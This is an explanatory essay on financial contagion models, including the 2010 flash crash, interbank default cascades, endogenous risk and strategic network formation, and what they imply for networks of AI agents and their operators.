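Whether AI's speed is dangerous depends on what has not sped up. Usually that is something that relies on people, such as noticing an error, deciding what to do and restoring a system. Similarly, faster withdrawals matter in a bank run because the bank can't raise cash any faster.

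### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official report that staff of the two federal market regulators published that September. According to the report, at 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

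This rule tied the program's selling speed to how fast everyone else was trading. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, so the program could sell faster while prices were falling. High-frequency traders, which use computers to trade within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last remaining buy orders at each price before slower traders could react.

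New buyers did not arrive fast enough to replace those orders. By 2:45:28, the E-mini price had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

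The original cause outlasted the pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market. The pause changed how fast selling could spread relative to how fast buyers could return. For five seconds nobody could sell, but according to CME Group (2010), the company that runs the exchange, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, which let buyers return. In the terms of the epidemic model, transmission stopped while repair continued. Slowing selling and buying by the same factor would have prolonged the crash without changing its course.

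We can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause, and CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard. The pause covered only one contract, and buyers of individual shares and funds continued to withdraw after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their values at 2:40. Kirilenko and colleagues still recommend wider use of short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, because they force traders to submit orders together instead of racing one another.

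### Which regime are AI agents in?

To place a population of agents in one of these regimes, a modeller needs to know how fast its links change, how fast errors spread and how fast someone repairs the damage. The 2025 and 2026 experiments covered in earlier sections partly answer the first two questions but not the third.

The speed of link changes is better documented than the speed of spread. In the 50-agent world of Alisch and colleagues, an ordinary conversation typically lasted under two hours, while bursts of activity on Moltbook lasted only minutes. Niu and colleagues measured how often a false answer spread per exposure. Converting that into an hourly rate, which could be compared with the length of a conversation, requires knowing how many exposures occur in an hour.

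In Alisch and colleagues' world, the links would be practically fixed for an error that passes between agents within a minute. If an error took a day to pass, most of the original conversations would be over by then. The annealed formula would not apply to this slower error either, because that formula assumes agents keep their degrees, and these agents mostly let contacts lapse without replacing them.

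The repair rate is probably the easiest of the three to control. *The effect of network mixing patterns on epidemic dynamics*, a study of contact tracing, gives the probability that an infected node passes on a disease before detection as τ/(τ + α), where τ is the transmission rate along a link and α is the detection rate. Suppose every agent has four fixed partners and passes an error along each link once every ten minutes on average. If operators take an hour on average to find and isolate a corrupted agent, the probability is 6/7 and R is about 2.6. To bring R below 1, operators would have to isolate corrupted agents in less than five minutes on average. If the agents changed partners constantly, operators would have only two and a half minutes.

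## What do default-cascade models miss when institutions react?

Banks react to a cascade from inside it, unlike operators who isolate a corrupted agent. A bank worried about a borrower can refuse to renew a loan, sell assets or hoard cash, and each step puts pressure on other banks. The banks in Gai and Kapadia's model do none of this and affect others only once they have failed. Economists have applied such models to real banking systems since the late 1990s, so finance has some of the best evidence on what a modeller misses by treating network members as passive nodes.

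### Default cascades in real banking systems are usually small

*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviews more than 15 studies of this kind. A typical study starts from an estimate of how much each bank in a country has lent to each of the others. The researchers then simulate one bank's failure, write off part of what it owes the others, and trace further defaults using the same equity rule as Gai and Kapadia.

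In Belgium, Italy and the UK, the worst simulated failure of a single bank brought down banks holding 16% to 20% of the system's assets. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. Simulations for Germany and the Netherlands produced cascades that destroyed up to three quarters of the system, but Upper assigns both scenarios zero probability. The German calculation left out guarantees that were in force at the time, and including them cut the damage to 15%. The Dutch calculation treated all other European banks as a single bank and let it fail. In a more recent review, Caccioli also reports that little contagion usually occurs once researchers calibrate the network to real data.

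Few countries record every loan between banks, so many researchers assume that each bank spreads its lending as evenly as possible. Upper expects this assumption to understate how often contagion starts and overstate the damage when it does. The results are hard to check against history because governments usually step in first. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, but almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures in one sample had involved a bailout.

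Upper's main objection is that the simulated banks "sit tight" while their borrowers get into trouble. Gai and Kapadia defend this assumption on the grounds that banks have no time to react. Upper accepts that defence for a default that nobody saw coming, but considers such defaults rare. The cost of insuring Lehman Brothers' debt rose for months before the investment bank failed in September 2008, and lenders' growing reluctance to fund it helped cause the failure. No major institution then failed because of its direct losses on Lehman. The damage came through a run on money market funds, which none of the simulations included.

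Müller's simulation of the Swiss banking system, which Upper describes, shows how much banks' reactions can matter. Every bank was solvent at the start, and then all of them called in all their loans to each other at once. About 20% of the banks, holding just over half of the system's assets, could not pay immediately. Their defaults spread until banks with almost 90% of the assets had run out of cash, although banks with just under 5% of the assets were insolvent. Complete withdrawal of lending is an extreme assumption, as is the assumption in default-cascade models that no bank withdraws.

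In *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (2007), an earlier version of the review written before most of the crisis, Upper concluded that the models might show whether contagion is a concern and which banks could cause it. Upper considered them less suited to stress tests or to choosing a policy during a crisis, mainly because of their "lack of behavioural foundations".

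### How much can the links add?

Simulations leave open whether a different network would have given a worse result. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, removed most of this doubt by finding an upper limit that holds for any pattern of links. They compare a banking system with an imaginary twin in which every bank has the same equity and the same outside assets (mortgages, securities and other claims on non-banks) but no links to other banks. Both systems suffer the same random losses on their outside assets. If L is the expected total loss with links and L₀ the expected loss without them, then

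L/L₀ ≤ 1 + Σ δᵢcᵢ / ((1 − β⁺) × Σ cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the value of bank i's outside assets and δᵢ is the probability that losses on those assets alone make it fail. β⁺ is the largest share of any one bank's debts that is owed to other financial institutions.

The formula combines a limit on how far losses spread with a limit on the initial shortfall. A bank passes on only its shortfall, the part of its loss that exceeds its equity. At most a share β⁺ of that falls on other banks, which pass on at most β⁺ of their part, and so on. As with errors near a tipping point, these amounts add up to at most 1/(1 − β⁺) times the original shortfall. The original shortfall occurs only with probability δᵢ. For many common distributions of losses, its expected size when it does occur is no larger than the loss the bank expected at the outset.

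Glasserman and Young estimated β⁺ from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test, which covered 90 banks. The highest value was 0.43, so a shortfall can grow at most 1.75-fold as it passes from bank to bank. If no bank has more than a 1% chance of failing from its own losses, links between banks add at most 1.75% to the expected loss. The banks had not published how much they owed one another, so Glasserman and Young assumed each owed other banks as much as it had lent them.

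They also derive a limit on which banks one failure can bring down. A bank can pass on at most its outside assets minus its equity, multiplied by the share of its debts that it owes to other institutions. If the total equity of a group of other banks exceeds that amount, the failure cannot topple the whole group through unpaid debts. Among the 50 largest banks in the European data, the most a bank could pass on in losses averaged 3.2 times its own equity.

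The bound applies to average losses, so it does not rule out rare disasters. If a banking system without links would lose 1% of its assets in an average year, an extra 1.75% of that loss would allow for one event in about 1,100 years that destroyed a fifth of all assets. The proof also does not cover heavy-tailed loss distributions, in which a bank that has already lost a great deal can expect to lose even more.

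The most important condition is that the probabilities of failure stay fixed. If they rise from 1% to 10%, the bound on the extra loss rises from 1.75% to 17.5%. These probabilities depend on asset prices, which depend on what banks do when they are frightened. Bankruptcy costs matter less. If every dollar of unpaid debt costs another 50 cents in legal fees and delays, the bound rises only to 4.2%.

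Glasserman and Young conclude that simple domino effects are limited and that serious contagion needs other channels, such as fire sales, in which firms dump assets to cover their losses, and a general tightening of credit. They especially emphasize losses of confidence, because a loan loses market value as soon as the borrower looks less likely to repay. According to the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, about two thirds of the losses from counterparty credit risk in the 2007–2009 crisis came from such markdowns and one third from actual defaults.

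The insurer AIG came closest to starting a default cascade in 2008. In the survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2015), Glasserman and Young explain that AIG had guaranteed pools of mortgages and other assets for several large banks. As those assets deteriorated, the banks demanded collateral. These demands brought AIG down, although losses in most of the pools had probably not reached the level at which AIG had to pay out on its guarantees. A model in which contagion starts only with a default would have shown no contagion until AIG was already failing.

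### Risk that the participants create

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, use London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, to explain the general problem. When it opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded onto it, and it swayed so violently that some had to cling to the rails. The bridge was closed for more than 18 months.

People take about two steps a second when they walk, pushing slightly left with one foot and right with the other. Each person therefore pushed the bridge from side to side about once a second, a frequency at which it swayed easily. If people walked independently, their pushes would mostly cancel, and the chance of a thousand of them falling into step would be practically zero. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge, people all adjusted their stance at the same time to keep their balance, which moved the bridge further and made them adjust again.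 In later tests, the sway increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more joined them. Engineers have since argued that the sway can begin before people fall into step, because each person's efforts to keep their balance can add energy to the bridge's motion. In both explanations, people react to a movement that they are also causing.

Danielsson and Shin define endogenous risk as risk that participants' own reactions create or amplify, and exogenous risk as risk that comes from outside, like an earthquake. They compare exogenous risk to roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel, and endogenous risk to poker, where the outcome depends on the other players.

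A bank that keeps its leverage (assets divided by equity) constant creates risk by selling assets when their price falls. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, equity of 10 and a target leverage of 10. If the price of its assets falls by 1%, it has assets of 99 and equity of 9, so its leverage rises to 11. To return to 10, it must cut its assets to 90, so it sells 9, nine times its loss, and repays debt with the proceeds.

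If the whole sector behaves like this bank, the sales lower the price again, so the bank loses more equity and has to sell more. The table shows where this process ends under two assumptions about how strongly sales affect the price.

| Response to the 1% fall | Total price fall | Assets at the end | Equity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank does nothing | 1% | 99 | 9.0 |
| It sells, and each 10 sold lowers the price by 0.5% | 1.7% | 83 | 8.3 |
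| It sells, and each 10 sold lowers the price by 1% | 4.1% | 65 | 6.5 |

A passive default model gives the same result in all three cases: the bank's equity is positive, nobody has defaulted and the cascade is over. Yet in the last case the sector has lost more than a third of its equity and sold almost a third of its assets. Each bank still has good reason to sell, because a small bank selling alone would restore its leverage without moving the price. The loss from the lower price is an externality that falls on everyone who holds the same assets.

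The US stock market crash of October 1987 involved selling rules of this kind. Danielsson and Shin draw on the report of the Brady Commission, the official inquiry. Many funds followed portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Funds with formal programmes held about $100 billion, or around 3% of the market's value. The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. The funds' rules called for sales of about $12 billion in that time, but they had sold only about $4 billion, leaving a large backlog when trading opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. These figures don't establish how much of the crash the selling caused.

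### Perceived risk and actual risk

The leverage target in the example was constant, but many banks have to reduce their leverage when markets become more volatile. They limit their positions by value-at-risk, an estimate of how much they could lose over a short period in unusually bad conditions. If a bank's capital must cover this loss and the estimate is 10% of assets, its maximum leverage is 10. If the 1% price fall also raises estimated volatility by a quarter, the loss estimate rises to 12.5% and the maximum leverage drops to 8. The bank with equity of 9 can then hold only 72 in assets, so it has to sell 27 instead of 9.

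Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, build a model around this feedback. The banks' beliefs about volatility determine how much they can hold, their trading affects how much prices move, and those movements are the actual volatility. In equilibrium, the two agree. Risk is therefore a fixed point, a level of perceived risk that leads to behaviour that produces exactly that level of risk. If V is the total capital of the banks, the solution is

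σ(V) = σ₀ × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x), where x = a/V

Here σ is price volatility and σ₀ is the volatility that news alone would cause. The constant a reflects the size of the other investors, who buy when prices fall, and how strict the value-at-risk limit is. Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function.

In Danielsson and colleagues' illustration, σ₀ is 40% a year and a is 12.5. With capital of 30, the formula gives a volatility of only about 2%, because well-capitalised banks buy when others sell and absorb most shocks. With capital of 12.5, volatility is 28%. With capital of 4, every loss forces the banks to sell, and volatility reaches 59%, well above the level that news alone would cause. With no capital, the banks have disappeared from the market and volatility returns to 40%.

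The same banks, following the same rule, can therefore calm a market or disrupt it, depending on how much capital they have left. A risk manager who estimates volatility during a calm period measures the calming effect and would have no data on what happens after capital falls. Danielsson and colleagues chose their parameters to resemble fairly risky shares rather than estimating them, so the percentages are illustrations. The model also leaves out the network, since its results depend only on the banks' total capital.

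### AI investors that run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that every institution facing a shock ultimately has to choose between running (selling or withdrawing money) and staying. Running early is safer if others are about to run, so each institution's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

In their model, an investor who runs gets nothing. One who stays pays a cost c, and receives b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the resilience of the system. No investor knows θ exactly, but each receives a slightly inaccurate signal of it. The investor who is just undecided has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ itself, so staying is worth b × θ − c on average. This is zero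 at

θ* = c/b

A crisis happens whenever the system's resilience is below this threshold.

AI gives investors better information, which makes each investor's signal more accurate. This doesn't move the threshold θ*, but it makes the response all-or-nothing. Fewer investors run by mistake above θ*, so AI calms small shocks, but nobody stays by mistake below it, so the run is complete. If shared data and similar models lead investors to rely mostly on the same public signal, they can coordinate on it, and the same conditions may then allow either a run or no run.

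Speed does move the threshold. Suppose a person who tries to run succeeds only with probability p, while an AI always succeeds. If AI makes up a share μ of the investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × ((1 − μ) × p + μ)

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 if all the investors are people, 0.4 if half are AI and 0.5 if all are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the other two. The all-AI threshold equals c/b, as in the version where everyone can run without delay, because AI investors lack the slowness that protects the system in this model.

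Danielsson and Uthemann present no data of their own, and some of their claims go beyond their model. They expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks they once took, but the model has only one decision and doesn't measure elapsed time. The prediction rests on general reasoning and on events such as the 2010 flash crash, which involved much simpler algorithms. They also cite an experiment in which algorithms learned to keep prices high together without communicating. This is evidence that software can coordinate through shared data, but it is weak evidence about runs.

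They also argue that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis is different and past data can't show how people will respond to it. That is plausible, but it conflicts with the assumption that AI has the more accurate signal. If the signal becomes less accurate in a crisis, the switch between staying and running would be less sharp than the model predicts.

The assumption that an AI investor rationally maximises its payoff is also untested here. The GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's study chose sellers mainly by price, even when they could recognise the ones that had cheated them. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents would run at the threshold this theory predicts.

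### Cascade models with more channels

Network modellers have responded to the criticism that their models treat banks as passive by adding the missing reactions. DebtRank, which Battiston and colleagues proposed in 2012, lets distress spread before anyone defaults. When a bank loses some share of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same share. The bank in the earlier example has equity of 4 and has lent 2 to each of ten borrowers. If one borrower loses half its equity, the bank writes off 1, a quarter of its own equity, whereas in a default cascade it would lose nothing.

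The result depends heavily on details of this rule. Suppose every bank in such a system loses 1% of its equity. Each bank's loans of 20 then lose 1% of their value, or 0.2, which is another 5% of its equity. In the original version of DebtRank, each bank passes on distress only once, so the process stops with a total loss of 6%. Some of the same researchers later dropped this restriction. Without it, the 5% loss leads to a 25% loss, and the next round wipes out every bank. Neither result is a credible forecast, since a bank that has lost 1% of its equity is almost as likely to repay its debts as before. DebtRank is more useful for ranking banks by how much distress they would cause, although the ranking could also change with the rule.

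Other models include fire sales. In Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin's model, stressed banks must sell an asset that others also hold. Banks in Gai and Kapadia's model sell only after they have failed, so it would miss the sales in the leverage example, where no institution fails.

The third channel is a shortage of cash. *Double Cascade Model of Financial Crises* (Hurd, Cellai and colleagues, 2013) gives every bank two buffers, equity and a stock of liquid assets from which it pays creditors who want their money back. A bank that runs out of equity defaults, as in the simpler models. A bank that runs out of liquid assets becomes "stressed" and recalls a fraction λ of its loans to other banks, which drains their liquid assets and may make them stressed too. Cash shortages therefore spread from lenders to borrowers, the opposite direction to losses from defaults.

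Recalling loans protects the lender but strains its borrowers. In the example, the bank has 4 in equity, so it fails if three of its ten borrowers default and it loses 6. If it had recalled half of each loan beforehand, it would have lost 3 and survived, but all ten borrowers, including the seven sound ones, would have had to find 1 in cash. Hurd and colleagues find the same trade-off across the whole system. When banks respond to stress by recalling loans more strongly, fewer banks default but more come under stress. In a stylised network based on 2011 data for 90 large European banks, only an extremely large shock triggered a cascade.

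A passive model would therefore overstate defaults and understate the shortage of credit. Hurd and colleagues state that this result assumes no fire sales. In their model, stressed banks that are still solvent always repay recalled loans in full, and the value of their other assets does not change. If these banks had to sell assets at falling prices to repay, hoarding cash could cause defaults instead of preventing them. Hurd and colleagues leave this question to later work.

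### Do more rules answer the objection?

In each of these extensions, banks no longer do nothing, but they still follow a fixed rule. Hurd and colleagues say that their banks respond mechanically and do not look for the best response. They set λ to the same constant for every bank throughout the crisis, and suggest that a more realistic model would let each bank's response depend on the demands it faces.

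Modelling institutions with fixed rules is not always a mistake, because some do follow them. Portfolio insurance in 1987 was a fixed rule, as was the mutual fund's selling program in the 2010 flash crash. A value-at-risk limit is also a rule, even though its effect varies with the market. For institutions bound by such rules, a cascade model that includes them may describe behaviour better than a theory of rational choice. The model needs accurate rules and a good estimate of how much sales lower prices. In the leverage example, doubling the effect of sales on the price raised the extra price fall from 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points.

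The extensions do not help when institutions change their behaviour because they expect others to change theirs. After Lehman failed, investors withdrew from money market funds that had never lent to it. By the end of that week, the US Treasury had guaranteed the funds' assets, which gave investors less reason to run. A withdrawal rate estimated before the guarantee would have poorly predicted withdrawals in the days after it, although the links were much the same. Upper doubted that models would be suitable for stress tests until researchers built them from first principles and included strategic behaviour.

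Danielsson and Uthemann model strategic choice without links between institutions, and their results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Hurd and colleagues include thousands of possible links but no strategic choice. The extended cascade models answer part of Upper's objection. They can show how losses and shortages spread if the institutions' reactions are known, and they are most useful over periods too short for those reactions to change.

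Baumann and Starnini measured only how AI agents respond to what their contacts have already done. Their prompts did not ask agents to consider what others were about to do, which is what matters in a run. Researchers could give language-model agents Danielsson and Uthemann's choice in the same way, vary the reported resilience of the system, and record how often the agents run. If the agents switched between running and not running at a resilience near c/b, the theory would have some support. If the switching point moved with the wording of the prompt or the agents' earlier experience, a fixed reaction rule would be unreliable even for agents whose links never change.

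## Do agents that choose their own links build fragile networks?

Economists who study strategic network formation, in which each member adds or drops links for its own benefit, often find that the resulting networks are fragile. This can happen even when members choose carefully, as banks do when they decide whom to lend to long before a crisis, knowing that a borrower may fail. The two members who form a link share its benefits, but part of the extra risk falls on everyone connected to them, whose consent they don't need. How much harm this does depends on how far failures spread, whether partners can charge each other for risk, and whether members can protect themselves.

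### One link too many

Blume, Easley and colleagues, in *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, reduce the problem to four numbers. Each link pays a to the node at either end. Once the links have formed, each node fails spontaneously with probability q, and a failure crosses each link with probability p, possibly over many steps. A node that fails loses the income from its links and pays b. If a node has d links and fails with probability φ, its expected payoff is

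a × d × (1 − φ) − b × φ

The failures themselves spread as in a static cascade model, with a critical degree of 1/p.

Blume and colleagues call a network stable if no node would be better off deleting all its links, and no two unlinked nodes could add a link that benefits at least one of them and harms neither.

The analysis covers cases where linking is a dilemma. The benefit of a link is much larger than the expected loss from a partner with no other links (b × q × p), but much smaller than the expected loss from a partner that is certain to fail (b × p) or over a link that is certain to transmit failure (b × q). Each network is then judged by the payoff of its worst-off member.

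In the best networks, the worst-off member gets slightly more than a/p, roughly the income from 1/p links that never fail. These networks therefore lie just past the critical degree. Stable networks lie slightly further past it, and their worst-off member gets only a tiny fraction of a/p. This small difference in links has a large effect because the risk of failure rises abruptly near the critical point.

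Suppose p and q are both 0.01, a is 0.001 and b is 1, so the critical degree is 100. In a large random network where everyone has d links, a node may fail spontaneously, catch a failure from a neighbour, or catch one that a neighbour caught, and so on. Below the critical degree, these chances add up in the same way as the errors near a tipping point described earlier, to approximately

φ = q/(1 − dp)

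The table gives the results in units of a, the income from one link.

| Links per node | Chance of failure | Payoff per node | Joint gain to a pair that adds a link | Joint loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −10 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 2% | 29 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 67 | 3% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 5% | 26 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 90 | 10% | −19 | −0.2 | 17.7 |

Payoffs peak at 67 links, where a pair's gain from another link equals everyone else's loss. The pair still gains from adding links beyond that point. At 80 links, one more makes each of the two agents about 0.05 percentage points more likely to fail, and each extra failure leads to an average of five failures, including itself. The pair takes into account only its own share of these failures, a fifth of the total. The other four fifths are an externality, which is why pairs keep adding links until each agent has about 90, even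 though everyone would then be better off with no links at all.

The formula overstates the damage near the critical degree because it can count the same node's failure more than once. Without the double counting, the best degree is about 70, and pairs stop adding links at about 95, where the payoff is −7. A node with no links gets −10, so no node withdraws and the network is stable. Everyone would gain if all nodes gave up a quarter of their links, but no single pair can make that happen.

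Both degrees are below 100, although the theorem places them just past the critical degree. The theorem describes the limit in which the payoff from a link is vastly larger than b × q × p, but here it is only ten times as large. If it were a hundred times as large, the same formula would put the best degree at about 90% of the critical degree instead of 67%.

### Why closed groups can do better

Blume and colleagues compare two ways of arranging the same number of links. In an anonymous market, agents choose how many partners to have but not who they are, so the links are random. In a clustered market, agents form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Only the clustered market can do better than a/p.

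Just past the critical degree, fewer agents fail in closed groups than in a huge anonymous market. In both, the links that would transmit a failure join some fraction θ of the agents into one large connected set. In the anonymous market, this set almost certainly contains a spontaneous failure, so an agent fails if it belongs to the set, which has probability θ. A closed group with about 1/p members has only about one spontaneous failure if p equals q, so an agent fails only if both it and that failure belong to the set, which has probability of about θ². At 5% past the critical degree, θ is about 0.094, so roughly 9% of agents fail in the anonymous market and 1% in the closed groups. These figures hold for very small p, and the advantage of closed groups is smaller when they have only 100 members.

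Closed groups make better outcomes possible, but agents left to themselves don't necessarily reach them. Blume and colleagues construct networks out of closed groups to prove that stable networks exist, and these groups have to be larger than is best for their members. At the ideal size, members would be so safe that agents in different groups would want to link to each other. The groups stay separate only when their members are too risky for outsiders to want to link to them.

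One group of the ideal size can survive among oversized ones, because its members don't want to link to the riskier agents outside. So some agents in a stable network can do well, and the theorem about lost welfare applies only to the worst-off.

### Charging partners for risk

Agents in this model cannot charge a risky partner more, but banks can. In *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2014) let each lender set an interest rate that depends on whom the borrower lends to. In a chain of three banks, this prevents harmful loans. If the middle bank's loan to a risky borrower would do more harm than good, the bank that funds the middle bank offers it cheaper credit in return for not lending, and the middle bank accepts.

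The solution fails in longer chains, because a lender charges for the risk to itself but not for the risk to its own creditors. Suppose 100 banks lend to one another in a ring, and a shock to any one of them causes 20 defaults. If one bank held cash instead of lending, the chain would break there. The formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues imply that the bank and its direct lender would avoid an average of about 0.4 defaults per shock between them, while the whole system would avoid at least 1.1. If the profit on a loan is worth between 0.4 and 1.1 times what a bank loses by defaulting, every bank lends, even though the system would be better off if one of them didn't.

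Acemoglu and colleagues also find that banks may lend to too few borrowers. Splitting a loan between two borrowers would shorten the cascades, but each bank prefers one borrower because a second would expose it to shocks from more places. Blume and colleagues find the reverse, that agents form too many links, in a model where every link carries the full risk. When a bank has a fixed amount to lend, adding a second borrower halves the loss on the first. Whether self-interest leads to too many links or too few therefore depends on whether a new link adds to an agent's possible losses or spreads a fixed amount across more borrowers.

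More flexible contracts may not remove the externality. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* (2025) finds that even if banks adjust their exposures to each other's investments, they still ignore the effects on the wider network.

### Safer conditions, denser networks

In *Network Formation and Systemic Risk* (Erol and Vohra, 2014), agents choose whether to fail. They form joint ventures, each of which later turns out well with probability α and badly otherwise. Each agent then either continues with all its ventures or abandons them all. In the main version, a single bad venture makes everyone connected to it, directly or through others, abandon all their ventures.

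Agents who expect this form closed clusters in which everyone is linked to everyone else. If each member has d partners, the cluster contains d(d + 1)/2 ventures and survives only if all of them turn out well. A member's expected income is therefore proportional to

d × α^(d(d + 1)/2)

If α is 0.9, the best d is 3, so agents form clusters of four, each of which fails 47% of the time. If α is 0.99, the best d is 10, and clusters of 11 fail 42% of the time. Each agent is then a little safer and expects more than three times the income. But in a population of 44, the probability that everyone fails at once rises from about 1 in 4,200 to about 1 in 31, because only four clusters have to fail instead of eleven.

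Systemic risk rises as ventures become safer, until all the agents join a single cluster. With 44 agents, this happens when α is about 0.9995, and the probability that everyone fails is then about 40%. Beyond that point the network cannot become denser, so making ventures safer reduces the risk, which falls to 9% when α is 0.9999.

These networks are fragile but efficient. Any damage an agent causes also harms the agent itself, so it takes all of that damage into account and accepts the remaining risk in exchange for the extra income. Erol and Vohra find that if contagion is weak and agents give up only when all their partners do, stable networks have almost twice as many links per agent as would be efficient. Efficiency also depends on larger groups being able to reorganise together. If only pairs can renegotiate, clusters of six are stable at an α of 0.9, although clusters of four would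 be better for everyone.

*Stochastic Epidemic Networks with Strategic Link Formation* (Xu, 2016) reaches a related conclusion for an infection that nodes can catch again after recovering. Agents choose how many links to have by weighing the benefits against the future cost of infection. The infection then never dies out, however slowly it spreads, probably because agents add links as it becomes rarer, until it can sustain itself again. This model therefore has no epidemic threshold, whereas rewiring raised the threshold a hundredfold in the adaptive epidemic model.

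### When choice produces safer or sparser networks

Not all models predict that agents form too many links. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, a survey by Jackson and Pernoud (2020), describes a model by Babus in which banks can commit to insuring each other against sudden withdrawals. In some of its equilibria (outcomes in which no bank gains by changing its own behaviour), contagion never occurs. In another model, by Farboodi, the few large banks at the centre of the network form too many links and the small ones around them form too few.

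Fear of contagion can also lead to a credit freeze, in which banks stop lending to each other and the network becomes too sparse. Jackson and Pernoud explain that a freeze can be self-fulfilling. If lenders withdraw because they expect borrowers to fail, the lack of credit makes the borrowers fail. The network is then safe from default cascades, but worthwhile investments go unfunded.

Agents who can buy protection may do much better. *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2016) models agents who can each buy links and immunity. An attacker then picks one unprotected agent, and the attack spreads from there, destroying every unprotected agent it reaches until immune agents block it. Each agent's benefit is the number of agents it can still reach afterwards.

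In any equilibrium, n agents form at most 2n − 4 links, which for large n is about twice the minimum needed to connect them all. Goyal and colleagues then consider an attacker that targets the largest unprotected group. If links and immunity have moderate costs, any equilibrium network with at least one link and one immunized agent is connected, and the attack destroys a single agent. Total welfare is close to the maximum for large n. In an experiment with more than 100 players, the resulting network was close to an equilibrium.

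This success depends on the generous assumptions that protection is perfect and there is only one attack. A network with no links can also be an equilibrium, and it is as unproductive as a credit freeze. In *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (La, 2015), agents can protect themselves, buy insurance or do nothing. For at least some parameter values, the probability that one infected node starts a large cascade still rises with the average degree, so the option to buy protection doesn't always offset the danger of additional links.

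A well-designed network may also not last if its members can change it. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited* (2026) describes a pattern of debts that directs spare cash to the largest set of banks that the cash can save. But linked banks would have reason to change how much they owe each other, so they would not keep this pattern.

### What a stress test in calm times can miss

A stress test applies a shock to the present network and counts the failures. The game of Blume and colleagues shows how misleading this can be for evaluating a safety measure. In the example, pairs of agents stop adding links when each agent has about 95, at which point roughly 9% of nodes fail. If a regulator halved p, the probability that a failure crosses a link, a stress test on the existing network would predict that about 2% of nodes would fail.

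But agents compare the income from a link, a, with the risk it adds, which is roughly b × p × φ, where φ is their partners' probability of failure. They therefore keep adding links until φ reaches about a/(b × p), so halving p doubles the failure probability they tolerate. They end up with slightly more than 200 links each, and about 17% of agents fail, nearly twice as many as before the measure and far more than the predicted 2%. They are still slightly better off, because the income from the additional links outweighs the losses from the additional failures.

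Acemoglu and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a policy can change the behaviour its designers relied on to predict its effects. A rule based on today's pattern of lending gives banks reasons to lend differently. Jackson and Pernoud give a historical example. The US National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864 introduced reserve requirements, and the banking system became more concentrated around a few banks in designated cities. This improved diversification but increased the potential damage if one of those banks failed. Jackson and Pernoud also cite a model by Erol in which banks that expect bailouts worry less about contagion and form a more concentrated network.

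A regulator's old map may show too few links between agents after a long calm period and far too many in a credit freeze. A stress test therefore needs a recent map, and a test of a permanent rule also needs a model of who would link to whom under that rule.

In Blume and colleagues' game, agents anticipate failures when they form links but do not react while a failure spreads, so each cascade runs on a fixed network. Static cascade models can therefore calculate the damage on any given network, but they cannot determine which network will form, because that depends on the risk of such damage.

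### Do the assumptions fit AI agents or their operators?

These theories fit the language-model agents in the partner-choice experiments poorly, but they may better fit the people and companies that run the agents. A company that connects its agents to another company's agents gains from the connection, bears the losses from its own failures and has little reason to consider the losses of third parties. Either company can usually refuse or end the connection, as the definition of stability assumes.

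If one company runs all the agents in a network, it bears the losses at both ends of every link, so it has good reason to stop near the best number of links. Over-linking is therefore more likely between companies than within one. Contracts that make each company liable to its direct partners would help, but Acemoglu and colleagues' result for long chains suggests that those partners' own partners would remain exposed.

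The models also assume that everyone knows how likely a partner is to fail, but an operator may have little idea how often another company's agent makes errors. If operators underestimate that risk, they will form even more links than the models predict. Agents that have to read outside messages to be useful are also unlikely to have immunity as reliable as in Goyal and colleagues' game.

An operator can, however, limit how many partners an agent may have, which is harder to impose on people. In the random network above, a limit of about 70 links would keep every agent near the best outcome, because each pair would want more links and stop at the limit. Choosing the limit requires estimates of p and q, and the right limit changes with p. If p doubled to 0.02, the critical degree would fall to 50, and agents with 70 links would be well past it.

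## Can agents fail together without being linked?

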